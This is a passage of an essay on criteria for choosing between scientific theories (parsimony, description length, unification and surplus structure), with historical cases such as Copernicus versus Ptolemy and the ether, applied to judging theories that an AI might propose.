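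Akaike's criterion gives a reason to expect better forecasts from a model with fewer parameters, without assuming that nature is simple. It can't rank theories that fit equally well and have the same number of parameters, because they get the same score whatever they posit. The reasoning behind it also doesn't apply to a parameter that affects no prediction, such as the speed at which Newton's whole universe might be drifting, because such a parameter can't fit noise and so can't make forecasts worse. In *Sober as a Judge*, Belot (2016) also doubts Sober's later case for parsimony, which relies on how such criteria behave as the amount of data grows without limit.

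The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends preferring simpler theories as the best way to reach the truth, whether or not the truth is simple. Suppose physicists want to know how many kinds of some particle exist, and the rarer kinds take longer to find. One physicist always answers with the number found so far. After they find two, a bolder colleague answers three. If no third kind appears for long enough, the colleague has to switch to two, or he would never reach the truth if there were only two. If a third kind then appears, he has to switch back to three. He has then changed his mind twice since the second discovery, and the cautious physicist only once. Kelly and his colleagues have proved more general versions of this result, in which preferring the simplest available theory minimises changes of mind in the worst case.

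The bolder colleague's first guess might still have been right. Kelly's result is about minimising changes of mind on the way to the truth, and it does not make the simplest theory probable today. The online notes *Occam's Razor* also find the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, though probably fixable. If no observation can ever distinguish the AI's theory from the accepted one, no discovery will force anyone to switch between them, so there are no changes of mind to minimise.

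Norton doubts that a general principle underlies appeals to simplicity. In *Model Selection*, he argues that scientists who make such appeals are really relying on background facts about the case. Akaike's criterion, for example, works because random noise hides the true relation. The choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus did not depend essentially on noise, so Norton thinks we can learn little about that choice from the criterion's success. Sober has similarly argued that parsimony can be reasonable in two fields for unrelated reasons.

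Tide prediction illustrates Norton's point. Forecasters add together dozens of waves with different periods, although a much shorter formula could fit a week of data. They choose the longer formula because they know the motions of the moon and the sun that raise the tides.

If Norton is right, an appeal to simplicity is only as good as the background facts it relies on. This could make simplicity an unfair test of an AI's theory, because the facts that make one law of gravity look natural and another contrived come largely from accepted physics, and the AI's theory may deny some of them. A physicist who called the theory too complicated might only be observing that it disagrees with what physicists already believe.

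### Whose language counts?

In the 1940s and 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how much judgements of simplicity depend on vocabulary. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined from 2050 onwards.

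Goodman argued that "grue" seems more complicated than "green" only because we define it in terms of "green" and "blue", which requires mentioning a date. He defined a second word, "bleen", as blue if first examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as grue if first examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. Both hypotheses have the same number of words and no free parameters, so none of the criteria above can separate them.

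Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in successful predictions. Entrenchment explains the preference better than it justifies it. It also puts new concepts at a disadvantage, although Goodman allowed them to inherit some entrenchment from older ones. If a long record were required, scientists would have had little use for "electric field" when it was new.

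The same problem affects methods that measure a theory's length. *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of minimum description length, which selects the theory that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For a formula with no numbers, the length is the number of symbols (ignoring brackets) times the natural logarithm of the number of different symbols.

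Suppose physicists describe a system by its kinetic energy K and its total energy E, while an AI uses the potential energy P, which equals E − K, and the total E. One law for some quantity says that it equals K × E and a rival says that it equals P × E. If every system measured so far had equal kinetic and potential energy, the laws are tied on available tests. Their lengths are as follows, in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms:

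| | In the physicists' terms | In the AI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| First law | K × E, 3.3 nats | (E − P) × E, 6.9 nats |
| Second law | (E − K) × E, 6.9 nats | P × E, 3.3 nats |

A difference of 3.6 nats has the same effect as prior odds of about 38 to 1. These odds favor the first law in the physicists' terms and the second in the AI's terms. Either preference could cancel nearly all the evidence that Dr. A had over Prof. B.

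A theorem in computer science shows that a theory's lengths in two general-purpose programming languages differ by no more than a fixed amount, because one can always add a program that translates between them. But that amount may be thousands of symbols, so the theorem doesn't help when two theories differ in length by only ten.

Measuring a theory's length in existing scientific language tends to favour the accepted theory, because the language developed alongside it. Using the AI's own language is no better, since an AI could introduce a single symbol for its whole theory. A fairer rule is to include the definitions of any new terms in the length. For example, defining P as E − K takes five symbols, and writing P instead of E − K saves two each time, so the new term makes the theory shorter after three uses. A concept that shortens many laws would quickly make up for the length of its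 definition, so this rule partly rewards unification. It still favours the accepted theory to some extent, because the definitions have to start from words that people already have.

If one theory is shorter in one workable vocabulary and its rival is shorter in another, length seems to give no reason to prefer either. If the same theory is shorter in both, that at least needs an explanation. McCormick demands that researchers declare simplicity as an assumption, and they should also declare the vocabulary in which they measured it.

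### Letting a program choose the formula

Anyone who writes a symbolic regression program has to settle these questions, because the program needs an exact rule for trading accuracy against simplicity. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo favour a Bayesian rule. They define a formula's description length as the negative logarithm of its prior plus the negative logarithm of its marginal likelihood, so the formula with the shortest description is the most probable one. The marginal likelihood already penalises free parameters, as it did for Prof. B, so nobody has to add a penalty by hand.

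They tested their program against PySR, a widely used one, on data that were just the number 31 plus random noise. They tried three amounts of data and four levels of noise, and their program always found that the answer was a constant. PySR, with its default settings, never did. It returned formulas that followed the noise instead. PySR picks the formula beyond which added complexity brings little improvement, and it can't pick the simplest possible formula because there is nothing simpler to compare it with. Different settings might have helped PySR, and a constant is an unusually easy case for a method that favours simple formulas.

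The prior in this method comes from a collection of existing formulas. A new formula has a high prior if it has few operations and uses addition, multiplication, sines and so on about as often as the collection does. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo concede that this choice is in a sense arbitrary, but it is at least explicit. It also illustrates Norton's point, since the program's measure of simplicity is partly a summary of the mathematics that people have found useful. An AI's theory built from unfamiliar operations would start with a lower prior.

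They add that the prior stops mattering as data accumulate, because the marginal likelihood changes with every measurement while the prior stays fixed. This is true of formulas that make different predictions, but when two theories always make the same predictions, the prior matters just as much no matter how much data accumulate.

Soltani and colleagues compared several criteria on seven known formulas. For each formula they generated 100 noisy measurements and made 100 altered versions that overfitted them. They then checked where each criterion ranked the true formula:

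| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum description length | 5.1 |
| Bayesian information criterion | 6.0 |
| Akaike's criterion | 8.9 |
| Fit to the data alone | 61.7 |

A penalty for complexity clearly helps, but no criterion ranked the true formula first for any of the seven. The test also favored simplicity, because Soltani and colleagues made the altered versions by replacing part of the true formula with a random expression, which probably made most of them longer than the original. They mention an earlier comparison on 20 real datasets in which no criterion was reliable. Criteria that stressed accuracy overfitted, and those that stressed simplicity missed real patterns.

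### When noise hides the true formula

Noisy data may not contain enough information to identify the true theory, so even a better program would not always find it. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, studied when this happens. They took a known formula, generated 40 datasets of 100 measurements with random noise at each noise level, and checked whether the true formula had the shortest description of all the formulas their program found. One formula they tested had the shortest description whenever the noise was below about 0.6, in the units of the quantity measured, but almost never when it was above 2.

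They estimated the limit by comparing the true formula with a trivial one that predicts the same number everywhere. The trivial formula fits worse but has a higher prior. With enough noise, the difference in fit becomes too small to make up for the difference in priors, and this happens at roughly

noise limit ≈ s × √(N ÷ (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N))

Here s is the standard deviation of the true formula's values, N is the number of measurements, k is the number of free parameters in the true formula, and Δ is how much longer the true formula is than the trivial one, in nats. For example, if the true formula has three parameters and is 10 nats longer than the trivial one, the noise limit is about 3.5s with 400 measurements and 6.8s with 1,600. Four times as much data therefore lets researchers tolerate about twice as much noise. The limit is an upper bound, because a third formula may overtake the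 true one at a lower noise level.

No improvement in AI can remove the limit. Only more data, better instruments or outside knowledge about the formula can help. Beyond the limit, the best available method selects a formula that is simple and false. The choice is justified, because the simple formula is more probable on that evidence. Its forecasts are about as good as the true formula's, since nearly all of the error comes from the noise, so a scientist who looked only at predictions would not notice that the formula was false.

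Well below the limit, the formulas that score almost as well as the best one all resemble the true formula. Choosing between formulas is most awkward near the limit, where Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that quite different formulas have similar description lengths and give incompatible accounts of the same data. They believe this is usual with real datasets. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses contradict each other about a crime.

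Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Suppose a complicated, wiggly curve fits some noisy data well. If the noise is large, many nearby curves fit about equally well, and some of them are smoother. If the range of such curves is wide enough, one of the smoother ones will have a much shorter equation. Breiman thought accurate models generally had to be complex, but Rudin thinks this is wrong for most noisy data in tables. When she tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors to estimate a probability. Power engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped her team find problems in the data.

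By "simple", Rudin means small enough to fit on an index card, so a simple model can be more complex than a straight line. Her argument shows that a simple model is likely to exist and to predict well, but not that it describes the real mechanism. Breiman had used the same effect to argue that statisticians can't infer from a good fit which mechanism produced their data, and Rudin's argument doesn't solve that problem.

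When an AI offers a complicated theory of noisy data, for instance in medicine or ecology, researchers can search for a simpler theory that fits as well, and they will often find one. Rudin warns that this effect may be much weaker when there is little noise. In fundamental physics, some measured quantities agree with theory to ten or more digits, so a simpler theory's predictions could differ only very slightly from those of a good theory and still fit as well.

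## Does explaining more facts from fewer assumptions count in a theory's favour?

Philosophers call it unification when a theory explains many separate facts from a few assumptions. A theory can unify more than its rival without being simpler. In its full form, Copernicus's sun-centred system of 1543 used over thirty circles, about as many as Ptolemy's earth-centred one, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The historian Thomas Kuhn concluded that the first astronomers to choose between the two could go only by taste. But Copernicus's system explains a pattern in the planets' motions that is a coincidence in Ptolemy's, and this may have been evidence in its favour.

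### Why Mars turns back at opposition

The planets usually drift eastwards against the stars from night to night. Every so often a planet slows, stops, moves westwards for some weeks or months, and then turns eastwards again. The westward movement is called retrograde motion. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn do it only around opposition, when the planet and the sun are on opposite sides of the sky.

In Copernicus's system, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are further from the sun than the earth is and move more slowly, so the earth regularly overtakes them on the inside. As the earth passes one of them, the planet seems to move backwards against the stars, as a slower car seems to slide backwards against distant hills when you overtake it. The earth is then between the planet and the sun, so people on earth see the two in opposite directions. Retrograde motion therefore has to happen at opposition.

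The system also determines how often the earth overtakes Mars. Mars takes 1.88 years to circle the sun, so it covers 1 ÷ 1.88 = 0.532 of a lap each year. The earth covers a whole lap, so it gains 0.468 of a lap on Mars each year and overtakes it every 1 ÷ 0.468 = 2.14 years, which is the interval astronomers observe.

Ptolemy put Mars on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the earth. Mars goes backwards when its motion on the epicycle is opposite to the centre's motion and faster. This arrangement doesn't determine how quickly Mars goes round the epicycle, or where on it Mars is at opposition. At a different speed, Mars could turn back several times between oppositions. To match observations, Ptolemy had to keep the line from the centre of the epicycle to the planet parallel to the line from the earth to the sun, separately for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

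If the middle of each planet's retrograde motion could have come at any angle from the sun, the chance of it falling within a given 10-degree window would be 10/360, or 1 in 36. The chance for all three planets would be 1 in 36 × 36 × 36, or 1 in 46,656. Copernicus's arrangement makes all three alignments certain. The figure of 1 in 46,656 overstates the chance under Ptolemy's theory, because the calculation assumes that each planet turns back exactly once between oppositions.

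### Counting facts and counting arguments

Friedman (1974) argues in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science helps people understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts they have to accept without explanation. His main example is the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. Physicists once had to accept three separate facts about how gases respond to pressure and heat, how fast they diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them. All three follow from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also explain the orbits of the planets and the motion of falling bodies.

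Friedman thinks familiarity has little to do with understanding, so on his view even a very strange fact can explain others. Most people are familiar with refrigerators but couldn't explain how they work. A moving earth was strange in 1543, but it replaced three unexplained alignments with one assumption.

Facts are hard to count. A follower of Ptolemy could put all three alignments into a single sentence and call it one fact. Friedman saw this problem and proposed counting two statements as separate if someone could have enough evidence to accept one but not the other. An astronomer who has watched only Mars has evidence for Mars's alignment but not for Saturn's, so the sentence still contains several facts. Friedman admitted that he had little to add about what makes evidence for one statement independent of evidence for another. Philip Kitcher raised a technical objection to the account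 in 1976. *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) argues that a small change would meet Kitcher's objection, but that the idea of independently acceptable statements has other serious problems.

Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* argues that the best set of explanations derives as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. A pattern is like a form with blanks and instructions for filling them in. A Newtonian pattern might have blanks for a body's mass and the force on it, and derive the body's path from them. Physicists use this same pattern for cannonballs, moons and comets. Posner and colleagues set a similar goal for AI systems, to find the smallest collection of reusable mechanisms that explains the largest collection of observations.

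A single empty pattern, such as "something, therefore something else", could fit any number of conclusions. Kitcher therefore also requires patterns to be stringent, meaning they restrict what can go in their blanks. He offers no formula for weighing stringency against the number of patterns and conclusions, and he accepts that the comparison may sometimes have no definite answer.

His account needs that missing formula to compare Copernicus with Ptolemy. Ptolemy also used one pattern repeatedly, with a large circle and an epicycle for almost every planet, so the number of patterns hardly favours either system. But Ptolemy's pattern lets him choose the speed and starting point of each epicycle, whereas Copernicus has to use the same orbit of the earth for every planet.

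### Facts that people can predict from each other

Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, avoids counting altogether. On his account, a theory unifies two facts if learning one of them would help someone who accepts the theory to predict the other, when the facts otherwise seem unrelated. The degree to which theory h unifies facts e₁ and e₂ is

U = log₂ [P(e₁ and e₂ | h) ÷ (P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h))] − log₂ [P(e₁ and e₂) ÷ (P(e₁) × P(e₂))]

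P(e₁ | h) is the probability of the first fact if the theory is true, and P(e₁) is its probability without assuming the theory is true. All the probabilities are based on general background knowledge, but not on the facts themselves. The first logarithm measures, in bits, how much either fact would help to predict the other if the theory were true, and is 0 if the facts would then be independent. The second measures the same thing without assuming the theory.

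For Mars, e₁ is the date of opposition and e₂ is the date when the planet is halfway through its retrograde motion. We divide the 2.14 years between oppositions into 36 equal parts and assume that each date is equally likely to fall in any of them.

1. On Ptolemy's general scheme, the dates are independent. The probability of getting the right part for both is 1/36 × 1/36, so the fraction in the first bracket is 1 and its logarithm is 0.
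2. On Copernicus's, anyone who knows one date knows the other. The probability of getting both right is just 1/36, so the fraction is 1/36 ÷ (1/36 × 1/36) = 36, and its logarithm is about 5.2 bits.
3. The second logarithm is the same for both theories, so it makes no difference to the comparison.

Over the three planets, Copernicus's advantage is about 15.5 bits, which is another way of writing 46,656 to 1.

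Myrvold then proves that this advantage is a matter of evidence. If support means the logarithm of the factor by which evidence raises a theory's probability, then

support from e₁ and e₂ together = support from e₁ alone + support from e₂ alone + U

Neither date alone favours Copernicus or Ptolemy, but the two together favour Copernicus, even if we don't assume beforehand that nature is simple or unified.

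The formula gives a misleading answer for a theory whose numbers have all been filled in. Such a theory already implies both dates, so learning one does not help predict the other, and the first logarithm is 0. The published systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus were of this kind. Myrvold therefore applies the formula to the general scheme behind each system, with the sizes, periods and starting positions left open.

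### What it costs to stipulate the link

Ptolemy added a rule that the epicycles stay in line with the sun. With this rule, his theory makes the alignments as certain as Copernicus's does, so the alignments raise the probability of both theories by the same factor.

Adding the rule lowers the theory's prior probability. Before looking at the sky, an astronomer who accepted epicycles would have had no more reason to expect this combination of alignments than any of the 46,655 others. Ptolemy's theory with the rule therefore starts out 46,656 times less probable than his general scheme, and this cancels everything the theory gains from the rule.

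Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, makes the same point with coins. Suppose two lists of ten coin flips are identical. One explanation is that somebody flipped a coin ten times and wrote the results down twice. Another is that there were two separate series of flips, with the added assumption that they happened to match. Both explanations predict identical lists, but two separate series have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching, so the added assumption is very improbable from the start.

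Copernicus's advantage can be much smaller than 46,656 to 1, because that figure treats the three alignments as independent. Suppose an astronomer already thought there was a 1% chance that the sun somehow governs every epicycle. She would then have given the three alignments together a probability of just over 1%, and Copernicus's advantage would shrink to about 100 to 1. Strong evidence against his system could also outweigh the advantage. Ptolemy believed that a spinning earth would leave clouds and thrown objects behind, and someone who accepted that physics could reasonably give Copernicus's system a very low prior.

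### Tycho's motionless earth

In Tycho's system, the planets circle the sun, which circles a motionless earth. The distances and directions between the earth, the sun and the planets are always the same as in Copernicus's system. Mars therefore also turns back at opposition in Tycho's system without any extra rule, and Myrvold's measure gives the two systems the same score. The alignments were evidence that the planets circle the sun, but not that the earth moves.

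Unification could favour Copernicus over Tycho only through other facts. In 1619 Johannes Kepler announced that the square of a planet's period, divided by the cube of its average distance from the sun, is the same for every planet. The length of the year and the distance between the earth and the sun give the same number. Kepler's law requires this match if the earth is a planet, but in Tycho's system the sun circles the earth each year, and the match is a coincidence.

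Myrvold finds another case in Isaac Newton's argument for gravity. Kepler's rule implies that the sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. The planets' orbits also keep almost exactly the same orientation in space, which implies the same law, because even a slightly different exponent would make the orbits rotate noticeably. If a single force law governs all the planets, either fact determines the exponent and lets people predict the other.

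More direct evidence began to arrive only late in 1610, when Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon. In Ptolemy's arrangement Venus always stays between the earth and the sun, so its sunlit side faces mostly away from us and it could never look more than half lit. Galileo saw it almost full, which meant it was beyond the sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement for Venus, but not Tycho's system. It also left open a compromise in which Venus and Mercury circle the sun while Mars, Jupiter and Saturn keep their epicycles.

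In 1729 James Bradley reported that stars shift back and forth over the year by about 20 arcseconds to each side. He explained this shift, now called stellar aberration, by the earth's motion. Just as vertical rain seems to slant towards someone running through it, starlight seems to come from slightly further ahead on a moving earth. The earth travels at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and a tilt of one part in 10,000 is about 20 arcseconds. The shift is the same size for near and distant stars. Aberration ruled out a motionless earth, and therefore Tycho's system.

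Tycho had looked in vain for stellar parallax, a much smaller shift that depends on a star's distance. Bessel measured it in 1838, and his result also counted against a motionless earth. A follower of Tycho could have accounted for the same parallax by stipulating that every star moves in a yearly circle in step with the sun, but this would add another stipulated link to the theory and one more coincidence for every star.

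The planets' alignments thus pointed to the right answer about their orbits 67 years before anyone saw the phases of Venus. One success does not prove that unification is a reliable guide, and philosophers tend to choose examples in which the unifying theory prevailed.

### Does unification add anything to the likelihood?

Myrvold accepts that if unification works through the probabilities of the evidence, it adds nothing beyond them. In a footnote, he illustrates this with a preacher who urges a Bayesian to raise his confidence in theories that unify the evidence, but only by exactly as much as he would anyway.

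The factor of 46,656 is already part of the marginal likelihood, the average used to decide between Dr. A and Prof. B. Someone who calculates that average for all the evidence together and then adds a bonus for unification counts the alignments twice. The formula is still useful because scientists rarely calculate the whole average and might otherwise overlook this part of it.

Marc Lange objected in 2004 that the measure leaves out what matters about unification, namely that a theory explains several facts by a common origin. He compared Einstein's hypothesis that light consists of quanta with the hypothesis that it doesn't but coincidentally behaves as if it did. Under either hypothesis, the same facts help predict each other, yet Lange thinks the evidence supported Einstein's more. Myrvold replies that the evidence raised the probability of both by the same factor, but that the coincidence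 was far less probable to begin with, like the two matching series of coin flips.

Lange also gave a medical example in which a common origin does not raise the score on the measure. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard 2018) discusses a version in which a patient has an inflamed lining of the lungs and a rash on the face. Lupus could have caused both, or flu could have caused the inflammation and an unrelated condition, Bloom's syndrome, the rash. If a doctor assumes that the patient has lupus, learning about the rash does not make the inflammation any more likely. The same is true if she assumes flu and Bloom's syndrome, so the two diagnoses get the same score.

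Myrvold thinks the choice between lupus and the combination of flu and Bloom's syndrome should depend on how common the diseases are. Suppose each affects one person in 1,000, independently of the others, and the symptoms are equally likely on either diagnosis. Only one person in a million then has both flu and Bloom's syndrome, so lupus is 1,000 times more probable. If lupus affected only one person in 10 million, the two separate diseases would be ten times more probable than lupus. Blanchard agrees that the difference lies in the priors but sees it as a second way for unification to count in an explanation's favour, because the parts of a unified explanation make each other more probable. Myrvold rejects any general rule that gives common origins a higher prior. He thinks it is enough to advise giving little credence to what one considers improbable.

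In *Discussion*, Forster agrees that Myrvold has found an important feature of unified theories, but thinks it is better understood as helping theories predict accurately than as giving them Bayesian support. On either view, unification gives no reason to prefer one of two theories whose marginal likelihoods are always equal.

### When an AI joins facts or splits them

An AI's theory and the accepted one may both fit all the data, but one may do so with fewer assumptions. Suppose accepted science uses one constant for the friction between rocks and an unrelated one for the flow of glaciers, and an AI's theory uses the same constant for both. Researchers could set the constant from the rocks alone and then predict the flow of glaciers. If the accepted theory would have allowed the glacier constant to fall anywhere in a range 100 times wider than the measurement error, a correct prediction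 favours the AI's theory by about 100 to 1. Researchers could use existing measurements, so this test might decide between the theories without a new experiment.

Jean Perrin argued for atoms in this way in the early twentieth century. He listed 13 phenomena from which one could calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The results agreed, and anyone who thought matter was continuous had to accept that as a coincidence.

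Researchers would need to see the AI's theory with its constants left open, because a formula with every number filled in would hide the link between the facts. They would also have to set aside what accepted science implies about which facts belong together. A physicist who starts out convinced that rocks and glaciers have nothing in common has already given the AI's theory a low prior, and should be able to defend that prior with evidence from elsewhere.

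An equation shared between fields may suggest a good hypothesis without supporting it. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta suggests that AI could search the literature of many fields for ideas with a similar structure. He cites Richard Feynman's observation that heat flow, fluid flow, diffusion and electrostatics share the same equations. Physicists reuse one pattern of argument across these subjects, which is unification in Kitcher's sense. But measuring how well copper conducts heat does not help anyone predict how fast ink spreads in water, so the shared equations do not unify these subjects in Myrvold's sense.

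An AI might also find a unified theory too easily for the unification to count in its favour. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, argue that unification supports a theory when it was surprising that any unified theory could fit the facts. They think this was true of Newton's gravity and Einstein's unification of mechanics and electrodynamics. Conspiracy theories also trace many facts to one origin, but people can build them so freely that finding one isn't surprising.

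In one of their numerical examples, the chance that the true theory is a unified one starts at about 18%. If a unified theory that fits the data was bound to exist whatever the truth, finding one leaves the chance at 18%. If such a theory had only a 10% chance of existing when the truth is not unified, finding one raises the 18% to 69%. For an AI that can combine any concepts in any way, the chance of a false unified theory might be more like 90%, and finding one would then raise the 18% only to 20%. Researchers could estimate this chance by repeatedly giving the AI real data on rocks and invented data on glaciers, and counting how often it still produced a theory that joined them.

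An AI's theory may instead split facts that people explain together. If the facts really are connected, the split theory has the same problem as Ptolemy's. Myrvold considers a theory in which a separate force acts on each planet. Measurements show that these forces all follow the same law, which Newton's single force guarantees but separate forces do not. A theory with a different force law for every sample of data, like the formulas that Vafa and colleagues recovered from their orbit network, would do even worse.

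But splitting a constant is sometimes right. Suppose the accepted theory uses one constant for four groups of measurements, and each group measures it with a precision of 1% of its possible range. If all four values agree, they favour the accepted theory over one with four separate constants by about a million to one (100 × 100 × 100, since the first value can be anything under either theory). If one value clearly differs from the rest, that is evidence against the accepted theory but not against the split one.

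Researchers have had to split what they once treated as one thing before. In the nineteenth century, jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions and densities. Castellani and colleagues give a more recent example from the study of the Indo-European languages. Some researchers linked the spread of these languages to the spread of farming from Anatolia, and others to horse riding on the Eurasian steppe. Each account explained two great expansions with one cause. Genetic studies of people and horses have since cast doubt on both accounts, and the languages may have spread in a more complicated way that no single cause explains.

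## Is a theory worse for containing something no test can detect?

A theory can explain many facts from a few assumptions and still contain surplus structure, the philosophers' term for something a theory posits that makes no difference to any observation. Newton's mechanics included absolute rest, which is undetectable if his laws are right. Two centuries later, Lorentz believed in an ether that his theory made undetectable too. Physicists eventually dropped both, and philosophers still disagree about why that was right.

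### Newton's absolute rest

Newton held that space exists independently of bodies, so every body is either truly at rest or truly moving. In the *Principia* he adopted the hypothesis that the centre of the solar system is at rest. His own laws explain why no experiment could confirm it. Suppose a body is at position x along a line at time t. Someone who moves along the line at a constant speed v gives it a different position, x′, at the same time:

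x′ = x − vt and t′ = t

For this observer the body's velocity is lower by v, but its acceleration is the same because v never changes. Newtonian forces such as gravity depend on the distances between bodies. The distance between bodies at x₁ and x₂ is x₂ − x₁ for both observers, since the vt cancels. Force, mass and acceleration are therefore unchanged, and Newton's laws keep the same form.

Instruments obey these laws too, so if everything in the universe were moving 10 km/s faster, every pointer would move along with its dial and give the same reading.

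In 1980, van Fraassen gave the example of a drifting universe, described by a family of rival theories that each combine Newton's laws with a different absolute velocity for the universe's centre of mass. At most one of these theories can be true, but no observation could favour any of them. Laudan and Leplin invented the bason, a hypothetical particle, in response to this example.

Newton had a good reason to believe in absolute space. Acceleration has visible effects, such as water climbing the sides of a spinning bucket, and he needed something to define acceleration against. Brown and Pooley (2004), in *Minkowski space-time*, stress that Newton did not think space acts on bodies. Leibniz rejected absolute space, partly because two universes that differed only in where they were or how fast they drifted could not be told apart, and he thought that indistinguishable things are the same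 thing.

Physicists can now drop absolute rest from Newton's theory and keep all of its predictions. On a graph with time running upwards and position running across, a body at rest is a vertical line, a body in steady motion is a sloping line, and an accelerating body is a curve. Newton's laws depend on the difference between straight and curved lines, but not on the difference between vertical and sloping ones. A spacetime with only the first distinction is called Galilean spacetime.

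John Earman turned this into a general principle in 1989. A symmetry of the laws is a transformation that turns every motion the laws allow into another allowed motion. A symmetry of spacetime is a transformation that leaves spacetime's structure unchanged. Earman's principle is that the two sets of symmetries should match. Adding a constant velocity to everything is a symmetry of Newton's laws but not of his absolute space, because it sets resting bodies moving. When the laws have a symmetry that spacetime lacks, as here, it is a sign of surplus structure. When spacetime has a symmetry that the laws lack, it has too little structure for them. For example, if the laws made heavy bodies fall towards the centre of the universe, a spacetime whose points were all alike would have no centre for them to fall towards.

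### The missing fringe shift

In the nineteenth century it seemed that physicists might detect something like absolute rest after all. They thought of light as a wave in the ether, a medium that fills all space. Lorentz, in *Attempt at a Theory of Electrical and Optical Phenomena in Moving Bodies* (1895), assumed that the ether is stationary. He meant only that its parts do not move relative to one another, because he considered it meaningless to call the ether absolutely at rest. But that is enough to single out one state of motion. The earth circles the sun at 30 km/s, so it should be moving through the ether for at least most of the year.

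In *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887), Albert Michelson and Edward Morley described an attempt to measure the Earth's motion through the ether. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along perpendicular paths to mirrors and back, and recombined them. The recombined light formed bright and dark bands, called fringes, which would shift if one half arrived later than before. Repeated reflections made each path about 11 metres long in each direction. The apparatus sat on a block of stone floating in mercury, so they could turn it slowly without bending it.

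If D is the length of a path, v the earth's speed and c the speed of light, the expected shift follows in four steps:

1. Along the direction of motion, light takes D/(c − v) to go out and D/(c + v) to return. In the total time it travels about 2D(1 + v²/c²) through the ether. Since v/c is 1/10,000, v²/c² is 1/100,000,000, and the extra distance is 220 nanometres.
2. Across the direction of motion, the light follows a slanted path because the mirror moves while the light is on its way. This path is about 2D(1 + v²/2c²), an extra 110 nanometres.
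3. One half of the light therefore travels 110 nanometres further than the other. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the paths, so the difference changes by 220 nanometres.
4. The wavelength of yellow light is about 550 nanometres, so the fringes should shift by 220/550, or 0.4 of the distance between them.

Michelson and Morley found that the real shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the predicted shift, and probably less than a fortieth. The shift is proportional to the square of the earth's speed relative to the ether, so that speed was probably less than a sixth of the earth's orbital speed. They did not conclude that there was no ether. They thought it might move along with the earth near the ground, and that a similar experiment on a mountain top might detect the relative motion.

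### How Lorentz's theory caught up with the experiments

Lorentz and the Irish physicist George FitzGerald independently proposed another explanation, that motion through the ether slightly changes the dimensions of solid bodies (Lorentz 1904, *Electromagnetic Phenomena in a System Moving with any Velocity*). If a body shrinks along its direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), an 11-metre path becomes 55 nanometres shorter. The light covers it twice, so the round trip is 110 nanometres shorter, which is exactly the difference between the two paths. The earth would be about 6 centimetres thinner in its direction of motion. Nobody could measure this with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink too.

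Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that the contraction hypothesis has testable consequences. Karl Popper had dismissed it as having none and as invented only to save the theory. If the two light paths have different lengths, contraction alone does not fully cancel the effect of the earth's motion, and the fringes should shift as the earth's speed through the ether changes over the day and the year. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this shift in 1932 and did not find it. The ether theory can account for their result if moving clocks, including the vibrations that produce the light, also slow down by the factor √(1 − v²/c²).

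Under the two assumptions together, passengers on a train moving through the ether measure a rod at rest in the ether as too short, even though their own rulers have shrunk. Suppose the train moves at 0.6c, so that everything on it shrinks to 0.8 of its length, and the rod is 10 metres long. The shortened rulers alone would give 12.5 metres, but the passengers get 8 because of how they set their clocks. To measure a passing rod, they have to mark both ends at the same moment, which takes clocks at two places on the train. They set these clocks with light signals, assuming that light travels equally fast in both directions relative to the train. According to Lorentz's theory it does not, so the front clock is set behind the rear one. The passengers therefore mark the rear end of the rod first, and the train moves 3.6 metres before they mark the front end. The marks are 6.4 metres apart, which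 is 8 metres on a shortened ruler.

Someone at rest in the ether also finds that the train's 10-metre rods are 8 metres long. Each side gets the same result for the other's rods, so neither can tell from the measurements who is at rest.

The match with Einstein's theory was not complete at first. Lorentz's theory of 1904 still predicted a tiny effect on an electrical experiment by Frederick Trouton, though one too small for Trouton's equipment. To match special relativity on every test, the ether theory also has to adopt relativity's relations between energy, mass and momentum. In its completed form, all the laws of physics are Lorentz invariant, meaning that they keep their form under this transformation, in which γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²):

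x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Einstein (1905) derived the same transformation from two postulates, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that light always has the same speed. He called the ether "superfluous". According to *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025), results that Lorentz and Poincaré obtained from the theory of electricity and magnetism became part of the account of space and time from which Einstein started.

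Norton counts Lorentz's theory and special relativity as strong candidates for being the same theory. *Lorentz's theory and special relativity are completely identical* goes further and argues that they agree even about space and time. But Lorentz thought that one state of motion is special, and if that is a real claim, it needs a reason.

### Surplus or coincidence?

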